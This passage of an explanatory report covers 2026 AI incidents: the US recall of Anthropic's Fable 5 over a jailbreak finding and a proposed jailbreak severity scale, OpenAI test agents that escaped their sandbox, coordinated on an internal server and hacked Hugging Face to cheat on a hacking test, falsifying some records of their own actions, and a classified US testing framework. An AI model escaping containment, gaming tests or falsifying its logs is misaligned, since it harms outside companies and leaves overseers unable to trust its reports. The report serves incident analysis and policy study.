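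Reports differ on how the warning reached the government. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had phoned the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, about the finding. The Financial Times reported that Jassy had raised only broader concerns about advanced models. Mowshowitz collected these and other versions in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, including a claim that Jassy had first tried to call Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who did not pick up. An anonymous source told Mowshowitz that the White House had asked Amazon to test Fable. Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice. It is therefore unclear whether Amazon had a good chance to show Anthropic the report first.

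Officials had Amazon's finding by Friday morning, but Anthropic apparently did not have it. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early that day trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic instead said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable and Mythos, citing a national security threat without describing it.

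The two sides disagree about whether Amodei was available. Officials told Fox Business that Anthropic had said he was at a wellness retreat. A source close to the company denied there was a retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick noted a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries might use the models, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic said the letter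 contained no specific details of the concern.

The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly and reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, and users had lost Fable by about 10 p.m. The government evidently wanted this outcome. The Wall Street Journal reported that Lutnick replied "That's the point" when Amodei told him the order meant Anthropic couldn't keep the model available.

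Later that day, Anthropic said it had reviewed a report it "believed" to be the basis for the order. So by then it probably had Amazon's evidence but still had to guess why the government had acted.

The Commerce Department often sends private letters telling a company that it needs a licence for particular exports, such as chips for named Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called the scope of the Fable 5 letter unprecedented. Because such letters are private, other developers and allied governments could not read the US government's reasoning or work out what might lead to another recall.

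### The testers lose the model

The order interfered with other bodies' work. The ban covered UK AISI's staff because they were foreign nationals, so the team that had made the most worrying progress against Fable could not continue without a licence. 0DIN also had to stop, and Hall expected more of its known jailbreaks would have worked if it had been able to finish.

The British prime minister, Keir Starmer, asked the administration to exempt British people and companies. It refused, and an official called exempting another country "completely illogical". Tom Tugendhat, a British MP, complained that dozens of hospitals and companies had lost the model overnight in the middle of important research. The European Commission's spokesman said that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners.

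The suspension also took Mythos 5 away from organisations that were using it to find and fix flaws in their own systems. More than 120 security and technology professionals asked the government to lift the restrictions and set up a new process for assessing AI risks, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. They addressed their letter to Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, who in April had been trying to get Mythos for more civilian agencies.

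### A serious warning or a minor finding

A senior administration official accused Anthropic of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). According to several of Fox's sources, officials had told the company that Fable would be the first test of the new executive order, and they thought it had brushed off their concerns.

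David Sacks, a presidential adviser, gave the fullest version of the government's case. He wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had bypassed the guardrails separating Fable from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. In his account, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, Amodei then refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks said the government had imposed the controls "reluctantly" and wanted to lift them once Anthropic fixed the jailbreak.

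Anthropic replied that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of one narrow jailbreak. In the demonstration it had reviewed, Fable found a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. A source close to the company said that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything. Anthropic also argued that no developer can yet prevent every narrow jailbreak, so recalling models over one would stop nearly all new releases. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent legal process.

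These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic did not take Fable down when officials asked, and it may have had nothing specific to fix. Officials could have settled whether it did by publishing what they told the company, but they have not.

Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, supported Anthropic on the technical question. After reading Amazon's paper, she wrote, "It's not a jailbreak" (Ma, 2026). In her view, Amazon's researchers had obtained the kind of help that people defending computer systems need. Her assessment calls for some caution because Anthropic chose to show her the paper, but Mowshowitz wrote in mid-June that he had seen nobody claim she was wrong.

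A weaker part of Anthropic's defence seems to be its June 12 statement that every potential jailbreak disclosed to it had produced either harmless answers or minor findings with no help specific to Mythos. Three days earlier, UK AISI had announced that it had obtained malicious answers and actions. Both statements could be true if other models would have provided everything UK AISI got, but neither organisation has published enough for outsiders to check.

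### What the later tests found

Anthropic and the government talked every day for the next two weeks. On June 26 Lutnick allowed organisations on an approved list, and their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5 again. He cited "significant progress" and wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day.

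By then Anthropic had reviewed Amazon's report with Amazon and the government. Anthropic said several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had found the same vulnerabilities. Fable had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them, which Anthropic's June 12 statement had left out. Every other model Anthropic tried, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

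This is good evidence that Amazon's examples gave attackers little they did not already have, but it does not show that the same technique would never have produced anything worse. To find out, Mowshowitz proposed a test on real software with an unrepaired flaw that Mythos could exploit and weaker models could not. Some testers would try to exploit the flaw using Fable and Amazon's technique, and others would try with the weaker models. If the testers using Fable did no better, the technique would not have unlocked the abilities that worried the government. Anthropic has not reported running this test.

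Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 percent of cases. That figure does not measure Fable's general resistance to jailbreaks. The classifier made Fable refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

Anthropic said that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought this of the old safeguards, its experts disagreed with the view of Fable that led to the recall. But only Anthropic has reported CAISI's opinion. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* relays reports that officials told CAISI in early June to stop publishing its evaluations. The lack of a public report has already caused some confusion. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) states that CAISI verified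 the 99 percent figure, which is more than Anthropic claimed.

### How much better coordination could have changed

The recall began with a failure to share evidence. Officials wanted Anthropic to withdraw a product used worldwide, and the company says they would not tell it why. Within hours of receiving the report, Anthropic found that other models could do the same things. If officials had sent the report on Friday morning, the two sides could at least have argued about the same facts before Lutnick signed his letter.

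CAISI had tested Anthropic's safeguards before, so it was the obvious agency to check Amazon's claim, but the detailed accounts of June 11 and 12 by Axios and Fox Business do not mention it. They describe an ad hoc response in which company executives phoned senior officials, who then phoned Anthropic. CNAS argued that the government needed a standing process in which CAISI and the NSA would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on other companies' models, judge their severity and inform the rest of the government.

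Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points to President Trump's decision in January 2025 to cancel an order under which the Commerce Department was to collect developers' own red-team results. Keeping that order would probably have made little difference here, because the government had helped to test Fable and Amazon's finding seems to have reached officials only after the release.

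The different responses to Amazon and UK AISI are more troubling. The US government recalled Fable after Amazon reported a finding that was reproducible with weaker models, but took no visible action when UK AISI, an experienced government tester, announced publicly that it could sometimes get Fable to take malicious actions. Officials may have had private reasons to take Amazon's result more seriously, but from outside it looks as if how a warning reached senior officials mattered more than its content.

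Even so, sharing evidence might not have prevented the recall. After learning that the controls were coming, Anthropic's leaders told officials that Amazon's technique was simple and worked on other models, but the officials were not persuaded. Their best argument, which Mowshowitz sets out before rejecting it, is that getting past Fable's safeguards was alarming however little the researchers obtained, because the next person might obtain much more. Anthropic judged a jailbreak by the harm it made possible, and had built in a margin for minor jailbreaks. Like the task force that debated the CIA's forum in 2008, the two sides had no agreed way to weigh the facts.

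Mowshowitz considered the government's technical claim nonsense but still thought Anthropic should have taken Fable down while it argued. This seems right for a short pause. A developer can't expect officials to wait for a complete analysis in a real emergency, and Anthropic could have restored the model within days if the warning had proved unfounded. It is harder to ask this of a developer when the government will not describe the emergency.

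Politics probably played some part. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court, and Just Security noted speculation that the government had singled the company out. The order's scope partly supports this suspicion. Amazon's finding concerned Fable's safeguards, yet Lutnick also restricted Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards by design and was available only to vetted partners. However, an official told Axios that other companies' models did not reach the level of Mythos. By late June, the administration was also not restricting Anthropic alone. On the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

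Poor coordination probably explains much of how a narrow finding became a crisis in a single day. It is a weaker explanation for the eighteen days before the government lifted the last controls. Both sides had the report for nearly all of that time. Building and testing the new classifier took some of those days, but the two sides were also negotiating over Anthropic's future behaviour. DW reported that the government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them proactively.

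Anthropic also promised to give officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to notify them quickly of significant jailbreaks. It set up a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock. These promises address the failures of June 12 fairly directly, but they depend on developers being willing to tell the government about problems. Ben Murphy, of the Institute for Progress think tank, warned that the recall had given developers a reason to say less.

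### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic and its partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, began drafting a common scale so that developers and governments could agree on how serious a jailbreak is. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below.

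Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools that are already available
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could find out about it

They add the four scores to get a provisional level. They can raise this level if the scores understate the danger, for example because the jailbreak has exposed a serious new flaw in widely used software, but they cannot lower it. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the result is CJS-0.

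Suppose a researcher jailbreaks Heron, the imaginary model from earlier, and uses it to find a flaw in a hospital's booking software. The jailbreak prompt is already on a public forum, so it gets the top score for discoverability. It works on the first try, so it also scores high on ease of weaponisation. It works on only this one flaw, so breadth is zero. The assessor then finds the same flaw in a minute with an ordinary free scanner, so capability gain is also zero. The finding is therefore rated CJS-0, despite its high scores on the other two criteria.

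If no scanner or other model could have found the flaw, capability gain would be above zero and the assessor would add up all four scores, even though Heron's answer would be the same. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed it just before then would have been severe, but today it would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. At the other end of the scale, Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes a CJS-4 example, a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack.

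If Anthropic's tests were accurate, Amazon's finding would probably start at CJS-0. That result is convenient for Anthropic, which created the scale, and an official worried about failed safeguards would not accept that the scoring should stop there. The comparison with existing tools is still useful because it makes part of the argument testable. But assessors can only make that comparison if they have the jailbreak and can try it on several companies' models. On the morning of June 12, Anthropic could not have scored Amazon's finding.

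CNAS proposed a different scale with four criteria. Three roughly match Anthropic's: how many kinds of request a jailbreak works on, how dangerous the results are, and how many people could obtain the jailbreak. The fourth, depth, is whether the jailbreak works for a single question, a longer conversation or an extended task that the model carries out itself. Anthropic's scale has no separate score for depth. UK AISI's team progressed in two days from getting single answers to getting the model through several steps of a task.

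Resilient Cyber, a newsletter on computer security, compared the idea with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. CVSS gave companies a shared vocabulary, but many used the scores to decide what to repair first, which worked badly. A flaw can score high even if no attacker is using it and the affected computer is not connected to anything important. CISA has since told federal agencies to use a method that gives more weight to such circumstances. Scoring jailbreaks has the same problem, because a jailbreak that works on a shop's customer service chatbot matters much less than the same one on a model that controls the shop's servers.

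The newsletter also objected to letting AI companies own a scale for judging their own products. It preferred an industry body such as OWASP, a non-profit that was already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. It argued that the worst outcome would be for every company and regulator to have a separate scale. CNAS and Anthropic had published their competing sets of criteria four days apart.

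## The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face

When the US government recalled Fable, officials worried about what an attacker might do with it. A month later, in July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked another company without anyone telling them to. OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack. They left their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for ways to cheat on the test.

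Hugging Face soon realised that AI agents had broken in, but did not know whose they were. OpenAI was running the agents and was unaware of the break-in. It took the two companies until July 20 to work out that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

### What OpenAI's staff saw before the attack

The agents were supposed to work separately. According to OpenAI's technical report, on May 12 one of them left a note on an internal server that stored software packages, asking the others for a missing file. Other agents found the note and added their own, using the server as a message board. By May 26, agents had also gained internet access from tasks that were supposed to be offline.

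Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed some of the forbidden internet access. The report does not name the team or say whom it told.

On June 27 a security tool detected suspicious scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and worked out that the agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

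Late on July 4 the agents overloaded the server and it went down. Responders discovered the next day that agents had gained administrator access to it. They took it offline, rebuilt it with tighter controls, and told JFrog, which makes the server's software, about a flaw the agents had used. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on July 7.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although an internal team had seen it in late May. According to the technical report, a second group at OpenAI, the responders of June 27, had also found this warning sign only a week before the outage, which makes the communication failure look worse.

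### Two investigations of the same attack

The agents were back on the internet by July 8, and they broke into Hugging Face's systems over the following weekend.

| Date | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| July 8–10 | Did not notice that its agents were online again | Did not know that the agents had found 14 of its users' passwords or access keys on the internet |
| July 11–13 | Did not know about the attack | Agents broke into its systems |
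| July 13–16 | Still did not know | Detected the intrusion, removed the attacker and told law enforcement |
| July 16 | Hugging Face's announcement made the break-in public | Announced the break-in, without knowing which model was behind it |
| July 17 | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data | Heard from OpenAI about the break-in for the first time |
| July 19 | Received an alert about activity in its own research systems and began stopping the tests | Did not yet know that OpenAI's agents were responsible |
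| July 20 | Found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company | Replied that it had already replaced two of them, and that the name of an OpenAI server had come up in its investigation |
| July 21 | Announced that its models were responsible | Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, supplied a statement for OpenAI's announcement |

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company used AI models to sort its security alerts, and several alerts together revealed the attack. It later changed the system so that a serious alert would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

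Hugging Face then tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial AI models. The models' safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from a hacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers. This was a small case of interference, in which one company's protection against misuse hindered another's defence.

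Hugging Face suspected either a jailbroken commercial model or a model that anyone could download. It had no particular reason to suspect a developer's internal test.

OpenAI's message of July 17 was the first good chance to connect the two investigations. Hugging Face may already have had the OpenAI server's name in its records, but neither company has published when it found the name. OpenAI was asking as a possible victim, so it had no reason to offer details of its own tests. Three days later the companies compared credentials and found that both had seen the same outside account, which the agents had used to store files. A pointer index could have flagged that match automatically if both companies had entered the account.

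### The activity on May 13

In September an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found signs that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face two months before the July break-in. According to *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Claims Journal, the agents had taken over two users' accounts and sent oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers as early as May 13. Two outside experts agreed that the activity matched that of OpenAI's agents. Neither the researchers nor OpenAI found evidence that the probing had caused a breach or was part of the July break-in.

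An OpenAI spokesman replied that the company had already disclosed the May 13 event. This is only partly right. OpenAI's technical report has an entry for that date, but it describes one agent using one exposed credential to look for a file. The report's table of events dates the earliest confirmed file that agents wrote to an outside platform to May 26. If Wiedermann-Moeller is correct, that date is thirteen days too late.

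OpenAI might have prevented the July attack if it had caught the probing in May, as Wiedermann-Moeller thought. But OpenAI's staff noticed something similar later that month and the tests continued, so another warning would have helped only if it had reached someone willing to stop the tests.

Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents hacked a software service before the Hugging Face incident* that OpenAI's agents had also attacked RubyGems, which distributes software packages, in May. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's staff learned its agents were responsible only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, found the evidence. OpenAI's list of affected companies therefore depended partly on what outsiders happened to find.

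### Which warning would have shortened the incident

Hugging Face had already removed the agents from its systems by the time OpenAI contacted it on July 17, so a match that day would have come too late to protect Hugging Face. It could still have helped OpenAI, because agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters on July 19.

Sharing information within OpenAI before it restarted the tests on July 7 would have helped most. If the leaders had known that agents were cooperating and had repeatedly got online, they would have had a strong reason to wait. They had treated the outage largely as a problem with one server, and once the server was back, the agents found new ways to communicate and get online.

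However, the on-call staff knew about the message board on June 27 and still thought the test could continue. They needed better information and a rule about when to stop. OpenAI has since adopted such a rule for the most severe alerts from the monitors that read its models' reasoning. It expects on-call staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company also plans to specify who can stop a test and who tells affected outsiders. It estimates that its new monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

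OpenAI could also have told other companies about the test in advance. Hugging Face was a foreseeable target because it hosted material related to OpenAI's evaluations. A short notice could have given the test dates, the names of the servers involved and a phone number that someone would answer at night.

With that notice, Hugging Face might have called as soon as it found OpenAI's server name. OpenAI could then have stopped the agents several days before July 19. The notice probably would not have prevented the break-in, since the agents moved quickly and sent some of their traffic through other companies' services. It could have done harm if Hugging Face's staff had mistaken a real attacker for a harmless test, so the notice would have to make clear that the recipient should block the activity first and call afterwards.

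A developer may not want rivals to know when it is testing an unreleased model, but it could leave the model's name out of its warnings. Deciding whom to notify is harder, because agents on the internet can attack almost anyone. A central register that companies could consult after an attack would reach more of them than individual warnings.

### Who had to be told

AI laws generally require the developer to report an incident, while cybersecurity rules usually require the victim to. The main rules also differ considerably in what they cover and how long a company has to report.

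| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control that injures someone or certain kinds of deception by a model | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, police or another suitable authority | In force since January |
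| New York's RAISE Act | Incidents similar to California's | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act | A serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | In force; the Commission has been able to enforce it since August |
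| US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) | A substantial cyber incident at a covered company in a critical sector | 72 hours after the company reasonably believes it happened; 24 hours after a ransom payment | CISA | Applies only once CISA's final rule takes effect |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission rule | A cyber incident that a listed company considers material | Four business days after it reaches that conclusion | Investors, through a public filing | In force since December 2023 |

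SB 53 applies to models that a developer uses only internally, but it is unclear whether it covered this incident. The incident did not fit three of the law's four categories of incident. Two require death or injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and the developer did not design the test to provoke it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives some grounds for applying it. The investigation found that agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and that roughly 7 percent of the records examined contained small falsifications.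 ExploitGym was meant to measure hacking, not deception, but OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to fool an automated marker and that this did not materially raise the risk of catastrophe.

If the incident was reportable and OpenAI discovered it on July 20, the California deadline was August 4. New York's 72-hour deadline would have been July 23, but the state's law was not yet in force.

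It is also unclear whether Europe's AI Act applies, because it mainly covers models that a company has put on the market, and an internal prototype did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did sell, also took part, but with fewer safeguards than the commercial version. The voluntary code, which OpenAI has signed, gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. If those five days began on July 20, OpenAI would have had until July 25.

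The American cyber rules helped little. CIRCIA can require a report only from the victim, and Hugging Face did not know whose model had attacked it. The securities rule covers listed companies, and Hugging Face was privately owned.

All these deadlines also start too late to solve the main problem. OpenAI could not report that its models had attacked Hugging Face until it knew about the attack. By July 5 it knew that agents had taken over one of its own servers, but none of these rules clearly required it to report a near miss that appeared to have harmed nobody outside the company.

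If OpenAI had been required to report such near misses within 72 hours, its report would have been due on July 8, the day the agents got back online. An agency probably would not have acted quickly enough to prevent the attack, but it would have had the report when Hugging Face announced the break-in eight days later. It could then have asked OpenAI whether its agents were involved.

### The reports OpenAI and Hugging Face made

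Hugging Face reported the breach to law enforcement before it knew that OpenAI was involved. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. Delangue said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

OpenAI told JFrog about one software flaw on July 6 and contacted Hugging Face on July 20. In updates to its July 21 announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the attack, and a few more in other tests. It said it was notifying the services' owners. In September it told Hugging Face about the activity Wiedermann-Moeller had found.

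Neither the announcement nor its updates mention a report to California's Office of Emergency Services, the EU's AI Office or any other government body. OpenAI may have made one privately. California exempts these reports from its public-records law, so outsiders cannot use that law to find out.

Hugging Face's chief executive wanted OpenAI to release the details of the attack for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyberdefence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. Forlini (2026) reported in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* that Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also called for much fuller disclosure. OpenAI published its technical report a month later.

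### Subpoenas from several states

In August, fifteen states sent OpenAI a joint letter demanding transparency and accountability, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The states also told OpenAI to stop the tests that led to the attack until it could show that it can run them safely.

Alabama went further on August 24 and subpoenaed all potentially relevant documents, data and information. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) says the state wants to know whether OpenAI broke Alabama's Deceptive Trade Practices Act or other consumer protection laws. These laws don't fit the incident well, because the main victim was another company, OpenAI said its customers' data was unaffected, and the prototype was never for sale. Alabama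 may have a better case if it finds that OpenAI misled consumers about its safety precautions.

Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California opened an investigation in September and announced a subpoena around October 1. Duball also mentioned reports that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to expand an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. In November, Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware's Department of Justice, which had approved OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company a year earlier, had also served a subpoena.

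The states wrote a joint letter but issued separate subpoenas, so OpenAI's lawyers will probably have to produce many of the same documents several times. The states could still agree on a common set of questions, as Europe's data protection authorities did for ChatGPT.

### What the outside reviewers could examine

OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check important technical findings and suggest improvements. CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's outside lawyers, an arrangement that can help keep a company's findings confidential.

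METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, examined the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They had roughly 1,300 records of individual agents' reasoning and actions and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They estimated that about 1,200 agents used the board between July 8 and 13 and that about 700 joined the attack.

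The researchers had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that often made mistakes. OpenAI gave them more data when they pointed out gaps, and it could remove non-public information from their report. The researchers said that, apart from the removals noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

OpenAI had asked the researchers seven questions about what the agents did and why. The assignment did not cover the earlier incidents in May, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs. The researchers also did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out. They could therefore explain how the agents cooperated, but not why OpenAI's staff failed to pass on what they had seen. The published account of that failure comes mainly from OpenAI. State investigators could test it by demanding internal messages and questioning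 the employees who handled the alerts.

### One report for many authorities

Companies complained about overlapping cyber rules long before AI agents started causing incidents. In 2023 the US Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal reporting requirements in force across 22 agencies, and seven more proposed. It recommended common definitions, deadlines and forms, and a study of whether companies could report everything through one website.

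CIRCIA offers a more limited remedy by letting a company skip a report to CISA if it has already given another federal agency substantially the same information within a similar timeframe and that agency has agreed with CISA to share it. This reduces duplication without forcing every agency to use the same rules, but each agreement takes time to negotiate.

The European Commission proposed a bigger change in November 2025. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would run a single entry point for reports required by several laws, including GDPR and the main cybersecurity directive, NIS2. At present, a cloud company that suffers an attack may have to send its cybersecurity authority an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. If the attack exposes personal data, the company may also have to report it to a data protection authority within 72 hours. Under the proposal, it could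 submit the information once, and the system would send it to the right authorities.

The plan would save companies work without changing which authority is responsible. Like any central store of sensitive reports, it would need strong security.

The entry point is still a proposal, and it would not accept incident reports made under the AI Act. In a case like this one, the victim's report would go through ENISA's system and the developer's would go to the AI Office. Even if the EU put both into the same system, someone would still have to notice that the reports described the same attack. Hugging Face and OpenAI made that connection through a server name and a shared outside account, so a common form should include such details and the system should compare them automatically.

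## The classified US testing framework of 2026

In early May 2026, two parts of the US government were making separate plans to test AI models. The Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The White House's cyber office was drafting a framework under which the Pentagon would test models before federal, state and local governments used them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, called for coordinated action across the government and gave agencies until August 1 to develop classified tests and a process for examining the most capable models before their release.

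### How a model becomes "covered"

The classified tests measure only how well a model can hack. Under the published White House text, a model above a certain threshold counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials.

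Suppose the developer of Heron, the imaginary model from earlier, has a new version nearly ready. It can ask the government whether the new version is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. "Trusted partners", organisations such as banks and power companies that the developer and officials choose together, then get early access so that they can find weaknesses in their own systems. The public may therefore have to wait more than 30 days.

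All of this is voluntary for the developer, and the order rules out using this section to create mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Developers have less control over the label. Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, pointed out that they cannot see or contest the NSA's benchmark (Breaking Defense, 2026). They can only decline to hand over the model.

The order has no provision for a bad result. If the tests showed that Heron was very good at breaking into hospital networks, officials could ask the developer to wait. If it refused, they would have to rely on other powers, such as the export controls they used against Fable in June.

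Several agencies share the work:

| Body | Classified tests and voluntary framework | Which models are covered | Clearinghouse for software flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Helps design both | Its director decides | Advises |
| Treasury | Helps design both | No stated role | Leads |
| CISA | Helps design both | Advises | Advises |
| National cyber director | Advises | Advises | Advises |
| President's science adviser | Advises | Advises | No stated role |
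| NIST, CAISI's parent agency | Advises | No stated role | No stated role |

The framework fixes one earlier problem, at least on paper. In April, CISA could not get Anthropic's Mythos Preview, although the NSA was using it. CISA now helps design the process and must help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. But the order provided no new money, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear which organisations should do the technical work of building the tests.

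### The clearinghouse for software flaws

When many teams use AI to search the same software, they are likely to find the same flaws, and its maintainers may receive the same report repeatedly. On July 14 the administration launched a clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE, partly to prevent this. The White House (2026) said the clearinghouse would "reduce duplicative scanning efforts" and tell defenders which flaws to repair first.

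According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, the clearinghouse receives reports of flaws through a platform that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute helped the government build. Engineers from industry and government check that the flaws are real, decide which matter most and work on repairs. A coordination hub passes the information to the organisations that need it. At the launch, officials were still working out how to share the information without leaks. This may be the hardest part, because attackers could exploit a leaked list of unrepaired flaws.

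This is the clearest case of deconfliction in the order, and it goes further than the police systems that only prompt two officers to call each other. But some of the same conflicts could arise. The NSA defends American networks and spies on foreign ones, so it may sometimes prefer that a flaw go unfixed. The CIA had a similar interest in keeping its extremist forum open in 2008. The White House's announcement does not specify who would settle such a disagreement.

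GOLD EAGLE also depends on a 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. Congress let that protection lapse for about six weeks in autumn 2025 and then renewed it only for short periods. Without another renewal, a senior official told The Record, "this effort is fundamentally challenged". Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches GOLD EAGLE AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) noted that it was also unclear how the clearinghouse would fit with the government's existing cybersecurity programmes. If companies have to report to all of them, the clearinghouse will add to the duplication it was supposed to reduce.

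### Seven unpublished pages

The White House announced on August 3 that the voluntary framework was complete, but would not describe it. An official acknowledged that it was unclassified but said "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

The next day, officials presented it to invited companies. The Morning Dispatch's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among those taking part. The companies had commented on a draft, but they could not scan or photograph the final version, even though the process needs everyone to follow the same rules. According to Axios, a month later they were essentially relying on memory and still had basic questions about how to approach the government and who would review their models.

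People briefed on the meetings told Axios some of what the framework contained. It defined a covered model as a closed model (one that its developer does not let others download) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define either of those terms. During the review, the model would stay in a secure environment with detailed logs of who used it. Officials from various parts of the administration would carry out the review, with no single office in charge. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the final product.

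Protect Democracy, a non-profit, asked for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued four agencies on September 1. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported.

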